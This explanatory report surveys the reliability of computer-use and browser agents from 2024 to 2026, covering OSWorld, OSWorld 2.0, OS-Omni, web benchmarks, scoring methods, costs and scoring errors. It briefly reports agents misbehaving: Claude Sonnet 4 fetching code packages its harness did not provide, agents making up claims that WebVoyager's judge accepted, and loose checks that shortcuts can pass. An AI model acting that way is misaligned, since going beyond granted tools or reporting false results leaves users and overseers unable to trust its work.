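# How reliable are AI agents that operate a computer or browser, 2024 to 2026

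## How screen and browser agents work and how success is scored

A computer-use agent is an AI system that carries out tasks by operating a desktop, its applications and its browser. A browser agent is a computer-use agent that works only inside a web browser. The user writes an instruction in ordinary language, and the agent reads, clicks and types to carry it out. Each agent is built around a model, usually a large language model that can take in images as well as text. People already use computer-use agents such as Anthropic's Claude Cowork, OpenAI's Codex and the open-source OpenClaw to browse websites, manage files and run desktop programs.

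Claims about the reliability of these agents rest mostly on benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks with a fixed way of scoring the results. The best-known desktop benchmark is *OSWorld* (Xie, Zhang and colleagues, 2024). Readers can learn much of the vocabulary for describing agents from it.

### One short task, step by step

In one OSWorld task, a user's Chrome browser opens funbrain.com at every launch, even after the user has cleared the cache, and the user wants this to stop. Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI progress, reproduces the request in a review of the benchmark. A run might go as follows (the screen details are illustrative).

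1. The agent receives the instruction and a screenshot of Chrome. The model picks out the three-dot menu in the top right corner and returns a command such as click(1895, 90), where the numbers are pixel positions. Software around the model carries out the click.
2. A new screenshot shows the open menu. The model returns a click on "Settings".
3. The settings page appears, and the model returns a click on "On startup" in the side column.
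4. The next screenshot shows that Chrome opens a specific page at launch, with funbrain.com listed underneath. The model returns a click on the option for a new tab page.
5. The last screenshot shows the new option selected. The model returns the command DONE in place of a click, and the run ends.

Harder tasks repeat the same loop of observing, deciding and acting more times. Xie and colleagues formally describe this loop as a partially observable Markov decision process. At time *t*, the computer is in a state *s*ₜ, and the agent receives an observation *o*ₜ and chooses an action *a*ₜ, which moves the computer to a new state *s*ₜ₊₁. The process is partially observable because the state includes every file, setting and running program on the machine, while a screenshot shows only what is on the screen. In the example, the final screenshot shows that an option is selected, but not what Chrome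 will do at the next launch.

The agent also decides when to stop. OSWorld gives it three special commands: WAIT when a program is still loading, DONE when it judges the task complete, and FAIL when it judges the task impossible. FAIL is sometimes the right answer, because Xie and colleagues included 30 impossible tasks, such as requests for a feature that the application does not have.

### What an agent can see and do

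A screenshot is the observation closest to what a person sees. OSWorld captures the whole screen, including the mouse pointer, at a default resolution of 1920 × 1080 pixels. The model must then turn an intended action such as "press Save" into exact coordinates, a step researchers call grounding.

Agents can also use the accessibility tree, a structured description of the screen that operating systems and browsers generate for assistive software such as screen readers. Each node gives one element's type (button, checkbox, paragraph), state and position. A model can use the tree to find the Save button by name and look up where it is. But Xie and colleagues found that the raw tree ran to millions of tokens, the word fragments that a language model reads, so they kept only the type, name, text, position and size of the relevant elements. The tree's quality also depends on how well an application's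 developers labeled its elements. A hybrid method called Set-of-Marks draws numbered boxes on the screenshot, so the model can answer with a box number and the surrounding software can supply the coordinates.

In a browser, the page's code is a third source. An agent with access to it can read text and form fields directly, including parts below the visible screen.

An agent's basic actions are those of a mouse and keyboard: moving, clicking, dragging, scrolling, typing and pressing key combinations. In OSWorld, the model writes these as short pieces of Python code and can use a loop to repeat an action many times. Many agents can also run shell commands (typed instructions to the operating system) or write scripts that change files without opening them on screen. Epoch AI gives the example of a spreadsheet task in which every blank cell in a range must be filled with the value of the cell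 above it. A person would do this in the spreadsheet program, but an agent can find out which file is open and change it with a few lines of Python.

The harness is the software around a model that passes it observations, carries out its actions and sets its limits. Some authors, including Epoch AI, call it a scaffold. The harness determines much of the behavior that a user might attribute to the model. For example, in the first OSWorld experiments, the harness gave the model only its three most recent observations and actions, so the model couldn't see anything older.

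A step is one round in which the agent observes, decides and acts, and the step budget is the maximum number of steps the harness allows. Xie and colleagues set the budget at 15, which they judged enough for most of their tasks. The later benchmark OSWorld 2.0 has a default of 500. Step counts can be hard to compare because some harnesses allow batching, where the model issues several actions before it sees the screen again. In *OSWorld 2.0*, Yuan, Zhou and colleagues (2026) ran Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 with and without batching. With batching, it averaged about 482 actions per task in 103 steps. With one action per step, it averaged about 190 actions in 190 steps. Batching saves time, but earlier actions in a batch may change the screen, leaving later ones to rely on an outdated screenshot.

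### Scoring by the final state

OSWorld runs every task in a virtual machine, a simulated computer that runs as a program on a real one, so an agent's mistakes don't damage the host machine. Testers can save the virtual machine's state as a snapshot and restore it later, so each agent starts from the same point. Before a run, a setup file downloads documents, opens programs and arranges windows. Many tasks begin partway through a piece of work, with a presentation half edited or several tabs open, because that is when people tend to want help.

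After the agent stops, the test software may save an open file or bring a window to the front to make the result readable. One function then fetches the relevant evidence from the machine, and another compares it with what the task required. For a task about deleting Amazon's cookies, the evidence is Chrome's cookie store. For a spreadsheet task, it is usually the finished file, which the script compares with a reference copy or checks for particular properties. For a task about drafting an email, the script reads the composing window through the accessibility tree. Xie and colleagues wrote 134 different evaluation functions for their 369 tasks. In the funbrain.com example, a script like this could look up the startup page in Chrome's stored settings.

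The score depends on the final result rather than the steps taken, so an agent that typed the address of the settings page, or edited the settings file with a script, would score the same as one that went through the menus. This is fairer than older tests, which compared an agent's moves with a single recorded demonstration and marked down any other route. But a checking script covers only what its author thought to check, and Xie and colleagues acknowledged that they had no efficient way to detect side effects, meaning changes that the user did not ask for and would not want. The scripts can also be wrong, as described in the section on what the scores leave out.

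### OSWorld and its repair

The 369 tasks run on Ubuntu Linux with common free programs: the Chrome browser, the LibreOffice office suite, the Thunderbird mail client, the VLC media player, the GIMP image editor and the VS Code code editor. Of these, 268 use one application and 101 use several. Nine computer science students built the set over more than three months, using forums, tutorials and help pages to find things people had wanted to do.

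Most of the tasks are short. Human testers needed a median of 112 seconds, although a fair number of tasks took 15 minutes or more. Epoch AI cites an analysis by Abhyankar and colleagues, which found that the median task can be done in as few as six actions, counting clicks, text entries and key commands.

The testers completed about 72% of the tasks, and that figure has been the human benchmark since. They were computer science students with basic software skills who had not seen the tasks or used the programs before, so someone who works in LibreOffice every day would probably do better. Epoch AI suspects that some of the failures came from ambiguous instructions, faulty tasks and lack of motivation.

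By 2025 some OSWorld tasks no longer worked as intended, and XLANG Lab, the University of Hong Kong group that maintains the test, released a repaired version on 28 July. XLANG Lab's *Introducing OSWorld-Verified* (2025) describes about two months of work by some ten people on more than 300 reported problems, many of them reported by AI developers such as Anthropic, OpenAI and ByteDance. Some tasks had broken because a website had changed. For example, speedtest.net had removed the export function that one task relied on. Other tasks had ambiguous instructions, such as a request for a "purple background", which could mean light or dark purple. Some agents had also found valid solutions that the task designers had not foreseen, such as installing an extension to do something in VS Code that the answer key listed as impossible.

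XLANG Lab says it mainly changed the evaluation scripts and left the instructions alone where it could. Epoch AI says in its review that the update also changed most of the instructions, and that about 10% of them have changed again since. Either way, scores from before and after July 2025 come from somewhat different tests. The number of tasks also varies slightly, because eight depend on Google Drive and often fail to load. XLANG Lab lets testers leave these out, according to its *OSWorld* project page, and many published results cover 361 tasks.

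### Copied websites and live ones

Changing websites are a bigger problem for tests that take place wholly in a browser, and the designers of these tests have dealt with it in two ways. One, used by WebArena, is to test agents on copies of websites that the testers run themselves. Because the testers control the copies, they can reset a site after each run and check what the agent changed on it. WebArena's 812 tasks come from 241 templates and are shorter than OSWorld's. When Xie and colleagues gave 100 WebArena tasks to their human testers, the median time was 35 seconds and the success rate was 88%.

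WebVoyager and Online-Mind2Web test agents on live sites. These have the clutter and obstacles of the real web, but they can change layout between runs, ask visitors to prove they are human, or block access from some countries. XLANG Lab ran into all three problems while repairing OSWorld, which also has some tasks on live sites. Testers also cannot check a real airline's or shop's records to confirm a booking or purchase, so success has to be judged from what appeared in the browser and what the agent reported. Copied sites therefore allow a cleaner comparison between agents, though live sites better reflect what a user would encounter at the time.

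### OSWorld 2.0

OSWorld 2.0, which XLANG Lab released on 26 June 2026, takes the first approach on a larger scale. Its 108 tasks, called workflows, take a skilled person a median of about 1.6 hours each, roughly 48 times as long as the original tasks. About 65% of the workflows require at least two applications or services.

Yuan and colleagues built 31 websites for the benchmark and gave most of them invented names, such as MailHub for Gmail, TeamChat for Slack, and VaultBank for an online bank. The new names keep an agent from going to the real Gmail after it closes a tab. Agents can still search the open web.

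In one workflow, the agent has to file a travel expense claim. It must read the reimbursement rules in a PDF, match receipts in the mailbox to bank charges, find the employee's details in an earlier report and fill in an old-fashioned web form. A new email can arrive while it works and change what the claim should contain. Other tasks require a fact that isn't in any file or website. For these, the agent can ask a simulated user, a second language model that is given a limited set of facts about the task and answers only from them. An agent that never asks has to guess or leave the information out.

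A single pass-or-fail check at the end of such a long task would lose most of the information about how the agent performed. OSWorld 2.0 applies an average of about 27 weighted checks per task to the final state. Most are scripts of the older kind. A language model judges what a script cannot easily check, such as whether an email suits its context, and these checks account for 11.5% of the total score.

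### Binary completion and partial score

The checks yield two figures. Binary completion is the share of tasks in which every check passes. The partial score is the average weighted share of checks passed per task. For *N* tasks, let *c*ᵢⱼ be 1 if check *j* of task *i* passes and 0 if it fails, and let *w*ᵢⱼ be the weight of that check, with the weights in each task adding up to 1. Then

$$\text{binary completion} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i}\prod_{j} c_{ij} \qquad\qquad \text{partial score} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i}\sum_{j} w_{ij}\,c_{ij}$$

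The product in the first formula is what makes it strict, since one zero turns the whole task into a zero.

A hypothetical expense claim task has 27 checks of equal weight. The agent enters the right amounts, dates and account codes and submits the form, but attaches the wrong hotel receipt. It passes 26 of the 27 checks, for a partial score of 96%. Under binary scoring the task is a failure, the same result as if the agent had never opened the form. If the receipt check carried a tenth of the total weight, the partial score would drop to 90% and the binary result would not change.

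Agents with the same average partial score can differ in how many tasks they finish. Suppose one agent finishes two of four tasks and makes no progress on the others, while a second does half of each. Both have an average partial score of 50%, but the first has a binary completion rate of 50% and the second has a rate of zero. Only the first has produced anything its user can use without further work.

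Binary completion is the better guide to whether to hand a job over, because a finance office will return a claim with the wrong receipt even if the rest is good. The partial score is more useful for telling a near miss from a run that made no progress. It is a poor measure of how much work is left for the user, who does not know which of the 27 items is wrong and may have to check them all.

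## From the 2024 prototypes to the agents of late 2026

When Xie and colleagues released OSWorld in April 2024, the best agent they tested completed about 12% of the tasks. It ran on OpenAI's GPT-4 and read the accessibility tree as text. Agents that worked from screenshots alone did about half as well. By August 2026, several agents completed more than 80% of the tasks in the repaired version of the test. But on a harder test released that June, the best agent in the initial evaluation completed only about 21%.

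### The first products

In October 2024, Anthropic became the first large AI developer to offer computer use to the public, in a beta for programmers. They could send Claude 3.5 Sonnet an instruction in ordinary language, and the model would return mouse and keyboard commands based on screenshots. Jackson (2024) reports in *Claude 3.5 Sonnet Can Control Your Computer* that the model scored 14.9% on OSWorld, nearly double the score of the next best system that used only screenshots.

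Anthropic warned its customers not to expect much from the agent, which was slow, made frequent errors, and had trouble with scrolling, dragging and zooming. It saw the screen as a series of still images, so it could miss a notification that appeared and disappeared between two of them. During one coding demonstration, it stopped its task and began looking through photographs of Yellowstone National Park. It was also expensive for what it did. Jackson mentions a user who paid about $1.30 to have it open and categorize a single web address.

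OpenAI followed in January 2025 with Operator, an agent that used a browser on OpenAI's servers while the user watched. OpenAI reported that the underlying model completed 38.1% of tasks on OSWorld, 58.1% on WebArena, which uses copies of websites, and 87% on WebVoyager, which uses live ones. The model could therefore look fairly dependable or mostly unreliable, depending on the benchmark.

The system's developer measured and published these scores itself. XLANG Lab later added the model to its list of verified results for OSWorld-Verified, the repaired test of July 2025. Yutori, a company that makes web agents, keeps a copy of that list, *OSWorld-Verified Leaderboard* (2026), which shows a score of 31.3%. The task repairs may explain some of the seven-point difference, and OpenAI may also have used a different harness or step budget.

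In July 2025 OpenAI replaced Operator with ChatGPT agent, which added a terminal and a text-only browser to Operator's visual browser. The same month, the search company Perplexity released Comet, a browser with a built-in agent, and OpenAI released its own browser, Atlas, in October. An agent inside the user's own browser can act in accounts where the user is already signed in, which makes it more useful but also makes its mistakes more harmful.

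### Passing the human score

In July 2025, the highest OSWorld-Verified score for a model working without a special framework was 43.9%, by Claude Sonnet 4. By the end of October, it was 62.9%, by Claude Sonnet 4.5.

Newer models gained more from longer runs. With a limit of 15 steps, Claude 3.7 Sonnet completed 27.1% of the tasks and Sonnet 4.5 completed 42.9%. With 100 steps, they completed 35.6% and 62.9%, so the gap grew from about 16 percentage points to 27. Raising the limit from 50 steps to 100 didn't improve the older model's score, but it raised Sonnet 4.5's by nearly five points. Extra steps help an agent only if it can notice that something is unfinished and make progress on it.

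Harnesses improved as well. Claude Sonnet 4.6 completed 72.1% of the tasks by itself in March 2026. In May the company Pointer reached 81.5% with the same model in a harness that also let it write code. Many of the highest entries on the list combine one company's harness with another company's model.

People had completed about 72.4% of the original tasks. Agent S3, from the company Simular, was the first system on the list to pass that figure, scoring 72.6% on 11 December 2025. It made ten attempts at every task and chose one to submit. With a single attempt per task, it averaged 66.0% over five runs. Testers can easily allow ten attempts on a virtual machine because they can reset it, but an agent sending an email for a user can't send ten versions and then choose the best.

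Systems that made only one attempt passed the human testers' score within three months. Lenovo's HIPPO Agent, which used Claude Opus 4.5, reached 74.5% in February 2026. OpenAI reported 75% for GPT-5.4 on 5 March, according to the website Future Humanism (2026), which said the release marked when agents became "a practical workforce". The three-point lead is weak evidence for that claim, because the testers were new to the programs and had worked on the tasks before the repair.

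Scores kept rising into the summer, but the differences between models shrank. Claude Opus 4.8 reached 83.5%. On 1 August its successor, Claude Opus 5, was at 83.4%, and Claude Fable 5, a larger model from the same company, was at 86.0%. The highest score, 90.2%, came from a framework by the company Intelligence Indeed. Most entries were run only once. When testers ran a system several times, its scores commonly varied by one or two points, so the 0.1-point difference between Opus 4.8 and Opus 5 was too small to show which was better.

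### The reset on OSWorld 2.0

OSWorld 2.0, released in June 2026, has far longer workflows and easily separated the agents. Yuan and colleagues found that Opus 4.8 fully completed 20.6% of tasks and had a partial score of 54.8%, while GPT-5.5 fully completed 13.0% and had a partial score of 49.5%.

The fall was even steeper for cheaper models. MiniMax M3, Qwen 3.7 Plus and Kimi K2.6, all from Chinese developers, each scored between 73% and 75% on OSWorld-Verified, slightly above the human figure. On the longer workflows of OSWorld 2.0, they completed between 2.8% and 4.6%. Opus 4.8 led these models by about ten points on the older benchmark, but completed at least four times as many workflows as any of them on OSWorld 2.0.

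Newer models have done much better. Snorkel AI, a data company that helped build the benchmark, publishes an *OSWorld 2.0* leaderboard that gives both measures. As of late November 2026, it listed GPT-5.6 Sol at 27.34% binary completion, about twice the rate of GPT-5.5 in June, and MiniMax M3.1 Flash at 26.85%, up from 4.6% for MiniMax M3.

The best result is less certain. The leaderboard has two entries for Opus 5 with the same effort setting and method. One shows 44.33% binary completion and a 77.67% partial score, and the other shows 31.43% and 68.31%, with no explanation of the difference. Two other measurements are closer to the lower partial score. Anthropic's partial score for Opus 5, averaged over five runs, was 70.6%, according to Steel, a company that sells browser infrastructure for agents and tracks published results. The benchmark's creators got 70.2% on a subset of the tasks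 that works without internet access.

Meta's Muse Spark 1.3 has a similar discrepancy, with 39.25% binary completion on Snorkel AI's leaderboard and 32.0% in Meta's own report. The higher entries may reflect a newer version of the tasks or the grading. The best agents now complete at least about a third of the workflows, up from a fifth in June, and possibly over two fifths.

The remaining scores come from the developers, and several are hard to compare because the developers used different task versions and graders, as the next section explains. OpenAI's launch page for GPT-6 Astra, a model released on 3 September 2026, gives a partial score of 72.6% on the offline subset but no binary figure, so it doesn't show how many workflows the model finishes. Google reported a partial score of 69.2% for Gemini 4 Argon on the same subset, the best of three runs. Anthropic reported 77.9% for Claude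 Fable 5.1, with 41.7% binary completion, but it had changed some of the tasks and the grading.

Systems can also rank differently on the two measures. Simular's newer agent, Sai, had a partial score of 73.0% and completed 28.25% of the workflows. The lower of Opus 5's two entries had a partial score almost five points below Sai's but completed about three percentage points more of the workflows.

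### Beyond Linux

All the OSWorld figures come from computers running Ubuntu Linux, which few office workers use. *OS-Omni* (Shen, Hsieh and colleagues, 27 November 2026) tested agents on Windows, macOS, Linux, iOS, Android and the web. The benchmark has 48 tasks for each platform, plus 12 workflows in which the agent uses a desktop computer and an Android phone together. The agents saw only screenshots and were allowed at least 300 steps per task. A task counted as a success if the final state of the device was right.

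Claude Opus 5.5, released in September 2026, had the highest average success rate of the models, at 68.5%, followed by GPT-6 Astra at 66.1% and Gemini 4 Argon at 58.6%. People averaged 77.3%. The 12 cross-device workflows together count as much toward these averages as the 48 tasks for any one platform, which helps Opus 5.5. If every task counts equally, Astra leads, with 201 of the 300 tasks solved to Opus 5.5's 200.

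Success rates varied much more between platforms than between these three models. On Linux, all three beat the human success rate of 74.6%, and Gemini 4 Argon reached 95.8%, but on iOS the same model reached 18.8%. The best agent on iOS, Opus 5.5, completed 41.7% of the tasks, compared with 75.2% for people. On macOS, the best agent completed 54.2%, compared with 79.8% for people. On Windows, the best agent was about 12 percentage points below people. Two of the three agents beat people on Android and on the web.

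An agent's score on Linux is therefore a poor predictor of how it will do on a Mac or an iPhone. Shen and colleagues don't establish why, but developers have been tuning agents on OSWorld and similar Linux environments for more than two years, so the agents' familiarity with Linux probably explains some of the difference.

Cheaper models again did far worse. DeepSeek V4.1 Flash averaged 30.4% and Kimi K3 22.0%. Qwen 3.8 Max completed only 6.3% of the Linux tasks, although Qwen 3.7 Plus had completed 73.3% of OSWorld-Verified. A gap that large suggests a mismatch between the model and the harness as well as a lack of ability.

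People needed an average of only 201 seconds for each of the tasks that Shen and colleagues describe as long-horizon. That is less than twice the average for the original OSWorld tasks and a small fraction of the time an OSWorld 2.0 workflow takes. So the success rates in the high sixties are further evidence about short tasks, on a wider range of devices.

For the newest models, developers have publicized results on broader tests of professional work. *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, from OpenAI, reports that GPT-6.2 Astra, launched on 17 November, scored 5.2 points higher than GPT-6 Astra on Agents' Last Exam. Yuan and colleagues point out that only 34% of the exam's public tasks name graphical software as the main tool, so a model could gain five points without getting better at using such software.

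OpenAI also reported that GPT-6.2 Astra scored 5.5 points higher than Claude Fable 5.2, which Anthropic had launched on 9 November. IBTimes UK (2026), in *OpenAI Launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol in ChatGPT Work*, notes that the measure gave partial credit and that the scores covered different numbers of tasks, 122 for Astra and 113 for Fable. Mediasat (2026), in *Anthropic launches Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2 AI models*, reports that Anthropic recommends Opus 5.5 over Fable 5.2 for everyday tasks, even though Fable did better on nearly every test Anthropic ran.

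The table below collects the main results. A dash means the test does not use the measure or the developer gave no figure. For OSWorld-Verified results that appear on XLANG Lab's list, the dates are taken from that list.

| Date | System | Test | Tasks fully completed | Partial score | Who measured or reported it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Apr 2024 | GPT-4 with accessibility tree | OSWorld | about 12% | – | Xie and colleagues |
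| Oct 2024 | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | OSWorld | 14.9% | – | Anthropic, reported by Jackson |
| Jan 2025 | Operator's model | OSWorld | 38.1% | – | OpenAI |
| Jan 2025 | Operator's model | WebArena | 58.1% | – | OpenAI |
| Jan 2025 | Operator's model | WebVoyager | 87% | – | OpenAI |
| Jul 2025 | Operator's model | OSWorld-Verified | 31.3% | – | XLANG Lab, copied by Yutori |
| Oct 2025 | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | OSWorld-Verified | 62.9% | – | XLANG Lab, copied by Yutori |
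| Dec 2025 | Agent S3, best of ten attempts | OSWorld-Verified | 72.6% | – | XLANG Lab, copied by Yutori |
| Mar 2026 | GPT-5.4 | OSWorld-Verified | 75% | – | OpenAI, reported by Future Humanism |
| By Jun 2026 | Claude Opus 4.8 | OSWorld-Verified | 83.5% | – | Cited in *OSWorld 2.0* |
| Aug 2026 | Claude Fable 5 | OSWorld-Verified | 86.0% | – | XLANG Lab, copied by Yutori |
| Jun 2026 | GPT-5.5 | OSWorld 2.0 | 13.0% | 49.5% | Yuan and colleagues |
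| Jun 2026 | Claude Opus 4.8 | OSWorld 2.0 | 20.6% | 54.8% | Yuan and colleagues |
| Sep 2026 | GPT-6 Astra | OSWorld 2.0, offline subset | – | 72.6% | OpenAI |
| Sep 2026 | Claude Fable 5.1 | OSWorld 2.0, modified | 41.7% | 77.9% | Anthropic, listed by Steel |
| Sep 2026 | Gemini 4 Argon | OSWorld 2.0, offline subset | – | 69.2% | Google, listed by Steel |
| By Nov 2026 | Claude Opus 5, lower entry | OSWorld 2.0 | 31.43% | 68.31% | Snorkel AI |
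| By Nov 2026 | Claude Opus 5, higher entry | OSWorld 2.0 | 44.33% | 77.67% | Listed by Snorkel AI |
| Nov 2026 | Claude Opus 5.5 | OS-Omni | 68.5% | – | Shen and colleagues |
| Nov 2026 | GPT-6 Astra | OS-Omni | 66.1% | – | Shen and colleagues |
| Nov 2026 | Gemini 4 Argon | OS-Omni | 58.6% | – | Shen and colleagues |

### Time per task

Anthropic's first warnings in 2024 included slowness, and by September 2026 OpenAI was advertising speed. OpenAI estimated, from what it calls latency simulations on OSWorld 2.0, that GPT-6 Astra takes roughly 40 minutes per task, compared with roughly 75 for GPT-5.6 Sol. Astra also had a higher partial score, 72.6% against 65.7%.

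Forty minutes is less than half the median time a skilled person needs for an OSWorld 2.0 workflow, but the person finishes the work in that time. Astra's runs end, on average, with more than a quarter of the weighted checks unmet, and someone then has to find and fix what is wrong.

The harness also affects speed. OpenAI updated the harness in Codex, its agent product, when it released Astra. It says Astra with the updated harness completes tasks on the Mind2Web benchmark 1.9 times as fast as GPT-5.6 Sol did in the existing product.

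### Cost per task

In the June tests, one OSWorld 2.0 workflow cost an average of $72.4 with Opus 4.8, $33.6 with Opus 4.7 and $25.5 with GPT-5.5, when each model could batch its actions. MiniMax M3 cost about $2.4. These averages include failed attempts. Dividing the average cost by the binary completion rate gives about $350 per finished workflow for Opus 4.8, $185 for Opus 4.7 and $196 for GPT-5.5.

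MiniMax M3 finished fewer than 5% of workflows. The same calculation puts its cost at only about $52, but that leaves out the time a person would spend checking which workflows it had finished.

Additional successes cost more with the second model switch than with the first. For 100 workflows, switching from GPT-5.5 to Opus 4.7 would have cost $810 more and finished about five more workflows, or roughly $160 for each additional one. Switching from Opus 4.7 to Opus 4.8 would have cost another $3,880 and finished two or three more, or about $1,600 each. The second estimate is rough because it rests on so few tasks.

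Yuan and colleagues found the same pattern in output tokens, the text a model generates as it reasons and acts. GPT-5.5 used about 37,000 per task, or a few thousand for each percentage point of binary completion. The Claude models used about 25,000 to 30,000 more tokens per task for each percentage point above GPT-5.5's completion rate.

Longer runs were also poor value. According to Snorkel AI's leaderboard and Steel's notes, running Opus 4.7 through all 108 workflows without batching cost about $2,470 with a limit of 300 steps and about $3,870 with a limit of 500. The higher limit raised the partial score by more than nine points, but the number of finished workflows rose only from 14 to 15. GPT-5.5 finished 13% of the workflows whether its limit was 150, 300 or 500 steps.

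Later systems appear to cost less per completed workflow. Simular reported that Sai cost $15.70 per task, which comes to about $56 per completed workflow, less than a sixth of the June figure for Opus 4.8. Simular measured this itself and co-authored the benchmark, so the figure needs an independent check.

Newer models cost more per token than Claude 3.5 Sonnet did in 2024. Claude 3.5 Sonnet cost $3 per million input tokens and $15 per million output tokens. GPT-6 Astra cost $10 and $50 at launch, and both GPT-6.2 Astra and Claude Fable 5.2 cost $8 and $40. Lower costs per task therefore have to come mainly from using fewer tokens or from reusing input the model has already processed. Reused input costs only $0.40 per million tokens with GPT-6.2 Astra. Reuse matters a great deal for computer-use agents because a harness typically sends much of the same history back to the model at every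 step.

OpenAI says that GPT-6.2 Astra scored higher than GPT-6 Astra on Agents' Last Exam at less than a third of the cost. If computer and browser tasks saw similar savings, repeated attempts and extra checks would become affordable on jobs where a single run is already expensive.

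## What the scores leave out

An OSWorld score of 80% means the checking scripts accepted 80% of an agent's results. The agent's actual success rate may be higher, because scripts sometimes reject good work, or lower, because some scripts accept bad work and some tasks have shortcuts. Two scores on the same benchmark can come from different sets of tasks, so the higher score doesn't always belong to the better agent.

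### Good work scored as failure

In *How Benchmarks Mis-Score Computer-Use Agents*, Dong, Ma and colleagues (2026) re-examined 150 published runs that benchmarks had scored as failures and judged 23 of the verdicts (15.3%) wrong. In 16 cases (10.7%), the agent had done what the task asked, but the scoring script rejected the result. In the other seven (4.7%), the task was broken. Five runs were unclear, and the remaining 122 were genuine failures, mostly because the agent planned badly or didn't notice what an action had done.

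In one WebArena task, an agent had to find which of the top ten posts in a books forum recommended a single book. It correctly listed all five but was marked as failing. A broken OSWorld task asked for the battery percentage on a virtual machine that had no battery data. In AssistantBench, a test of questions about the open web, an agent looking for a place to eat got an error from one search engine and a CAPTCHA, a puzzle meant to stop automated visitors, from another.

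The sample had 57 runs from OSWorld and 23 or 24 from each of four web benchmarks, spread across several agents. Two language models, GPT-5.5 and Claude Sonnet, judged every run from its screenshots, actions and recorded reasoning. Without seeing the models' verdicts, two groups of people then judged 104 of the runs, including all 74 on which the models had disagreed in some way.

Dong and colleagues found 10 wrong verdicts among 57 OSWorld runs, five among 23 from WebArena and none among 24 from WorkArena, which checks records in office software. These samples are too small to rank the benchmarks by error rate. Even for all 150 runs, the 95% confidence interval is 10.4% to 22.0%. The error rate also depends on the judge. On the 104 runs that everyone reviewed, it ranged from 7.7% for one language model to 20.2% for one group of people.

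The 15.3% is a share of failures, so it can't be added directly to an agent's score. If an agent scores *s* and a share *e* of its recorded failures are successes that scripts wrongly rejected, its corrected score is *s* + *e*(1 − *s*). On OSWorld, scripts had rejected good work in eight of the 57 runs, so *e* is about 14%. An agent that scored 60% would gain about six points, and one that scored 85% would gain about two. The second estimate may be too low. As an agent improves, its genuine failures become rarer while the bad checks remain, so bad checks should account for a larger share of its recorded failures.

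Dong and colleagues did not examine any runs that the benchmarks had scored as successes. Their figures therefore can't show whether OSWorld scores are too low overall, because runs wrongly scored as successes could offset those wrongly scored as failures.

Older evidence suggests a larger error for WebArena. *An Illusion of Progress?* (Xue, Qi and colleagues, 2025) cites a comparison in which human judges found that an agent using Claude 3.7 Sonnet had completed 55.1% of its tasks, while its score under the benchmark's own rules was 30.8%. By the human judges' standard, at least a third of the agent's recorded failures were successes.

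### Loose checks and shortcuts in OSWorld

Some OSWorld scoring scripts pass incorrect results. In one task from Epoch AI's review of the benchmark, a spreadsheet is zoomed in to 260% and the user asks the agent to zoom out a little. The script checks only that the zoom level has gone down, so an agent that zooms out to 10% passes.

Epoch AI estimates that about 10% of tasks have serious errors, some of which lower the agent's score. A car rental task gives dates but no times, yet the scoring script requires noon. The answer key for a price calculation contains 24.93, but Epoch AI got 25.27. The funbrain.com request about Chrome's startup page ends with "What should I do?", so an agent that took this literally and gave advice would fail. The 10% estimate depends on the judgment of one reviewer who sorted all the tasks and a second who checked a random sample.

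At the time of the review, the best agents scored almost 70%. The top system on Yutori's copy of the official list has since reached 90.2%. If a tenth of the tasks are still faulty, further gains may come partly from matching wrong answers in the key.

Many tasks also require little use of windows and menus. Epoch AI found that an agent could complete about 15% of the tasks with a terminal alone, and in another 30% it could replace much of the clicking with scripts. Claude Sonnet 4 downloaded spreadsheet-editing packages even though its harness gave it no tool for running code. This may not matter to a user who only wants the finished spreadsheet, but it makes a high score weaker evidence of how well an agent handles work that can't be done with scripts, such as filling in another company's web form.

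Other tasks require the agent to guess what the user meant. One instruction is to align "the first textbox" on a slide to the right. This could mean moving the box or aligning the text inside it, and on some slides the box belongs to a group. Epoch AI's two reviewers disagreed about whether the task was fair. They reasoned that ambiguity affects at most 28% of tasks, since people had completed about 72%. But that limit excludes any unclear tasks that people completed by guessing correctly, as they may have done.

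### Live-web scores in 2025 and since

By early 2025, developers were reporting success rates near 90% on WebVoyager. Xue and colleagues tested how hard the benchmark was by building an agent that could only enter a Google query and open one of the results to look for the answer. It completed 51% of 100 sampled tasks. WebVoyager's automatic judge also scored agents too highly, because it relied on their final answers and often accepted claims they had made up.

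Xue and colleagues built Online-Mind2Web, with 300 tasks on 136 live sites. They discarded many older tasks because 47% of the 650 they examined had become invalid or had outdated reference solutions. They started each agent on a named website and told it not to use Google, and at least two people judged every run. Operator completed 61.3% of the tasks, compared with the 87% that OpenAI had reported on the WebVoyager benchmark. An agent built on Claude 3.7 Sonnet completed 56.3%. The other four agents completed between 28.0% and 30.7%, and the best of them, SeeAct, dated from early 2024.

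The best agents have since become much better at this test. Careerflow's *Submit Your Agent for Evaluation* lists human-judged scores of 97.67% for Hark's Handoff and 97.3% for Yutori's Navigator n1.5. It also lists 57.3% for another company's agent, built on GPT-5.4, so the choice of product can matter a great deal. Most of the tasks are short, since a person needs ten steps or fewer for 226 of the 300, and the benchmark leaves out sites with strong defenses against bots.

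Scores also depend on whether a person or an automatic judge decides if the agent completed the task. In results from Yutori, listed on Steel's website, Steel.dev, people credited Google's Gemini 2.5 Computer Use with 69.0% of the tasks, while an automatic judge credited it with 57.3%. For Claude 4.0, the figures were 61.0% and 47.7%, so the same agent can score 12 or 13 points higher when people judge it.

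OSU NLP Group, which maintains the benchmark, publishes separate rankings for the two methods. It also tells developers to leave an agent's final answer out of the record they submit for automatic judging, to avoid the false successes seen on WebVoyager. Under this rule, an agent that opens the right page but tells its user the wrong price could still pass.

Independent tests on live sites are scarcer than developers' claims. *Holistic Agent Leaderboard* (2025), a Princeton project, tested 22 combinations of models and harnesses on Online-Mind2Web. The best, GPT-5 in the SeeAct harness, reached 42.3%. Claude Sonnet 4 reached 40.0% in one harness and 36.7% in another. According to the project's *Online Mind2Web* page, the team has stopped adding new models while it works on measuring reliability, so its results can't confirm the recent scores above 97%.

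### How 28% became three quarters

In August 2026, Simular published a score of 73.0% for its agent Sai on OSWorld 2.0. Cross (2026), in *AI Agents Reach 73% on OSWorld 2.0 Benchmark*, called this a "success rate" and concluded that Sai could handle "roughly three-quarters" of the tasks without human intervention, leaving the remaining 27% as exceptions for people to deal with.

But 73.0% was Sai's partial score. Its binary completion was 28.25%, so nearly 72 of every 100 workflows ended with at least one check unmet. How much of the work in those unfinished workflows was right follows from the two figures. Finished workflows contribute 28.25 points to the average, and the other 71.75% of workflows contribute the rest:

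$$\frac{73.0 - 28.25}{71.75} \approx 0.62$$

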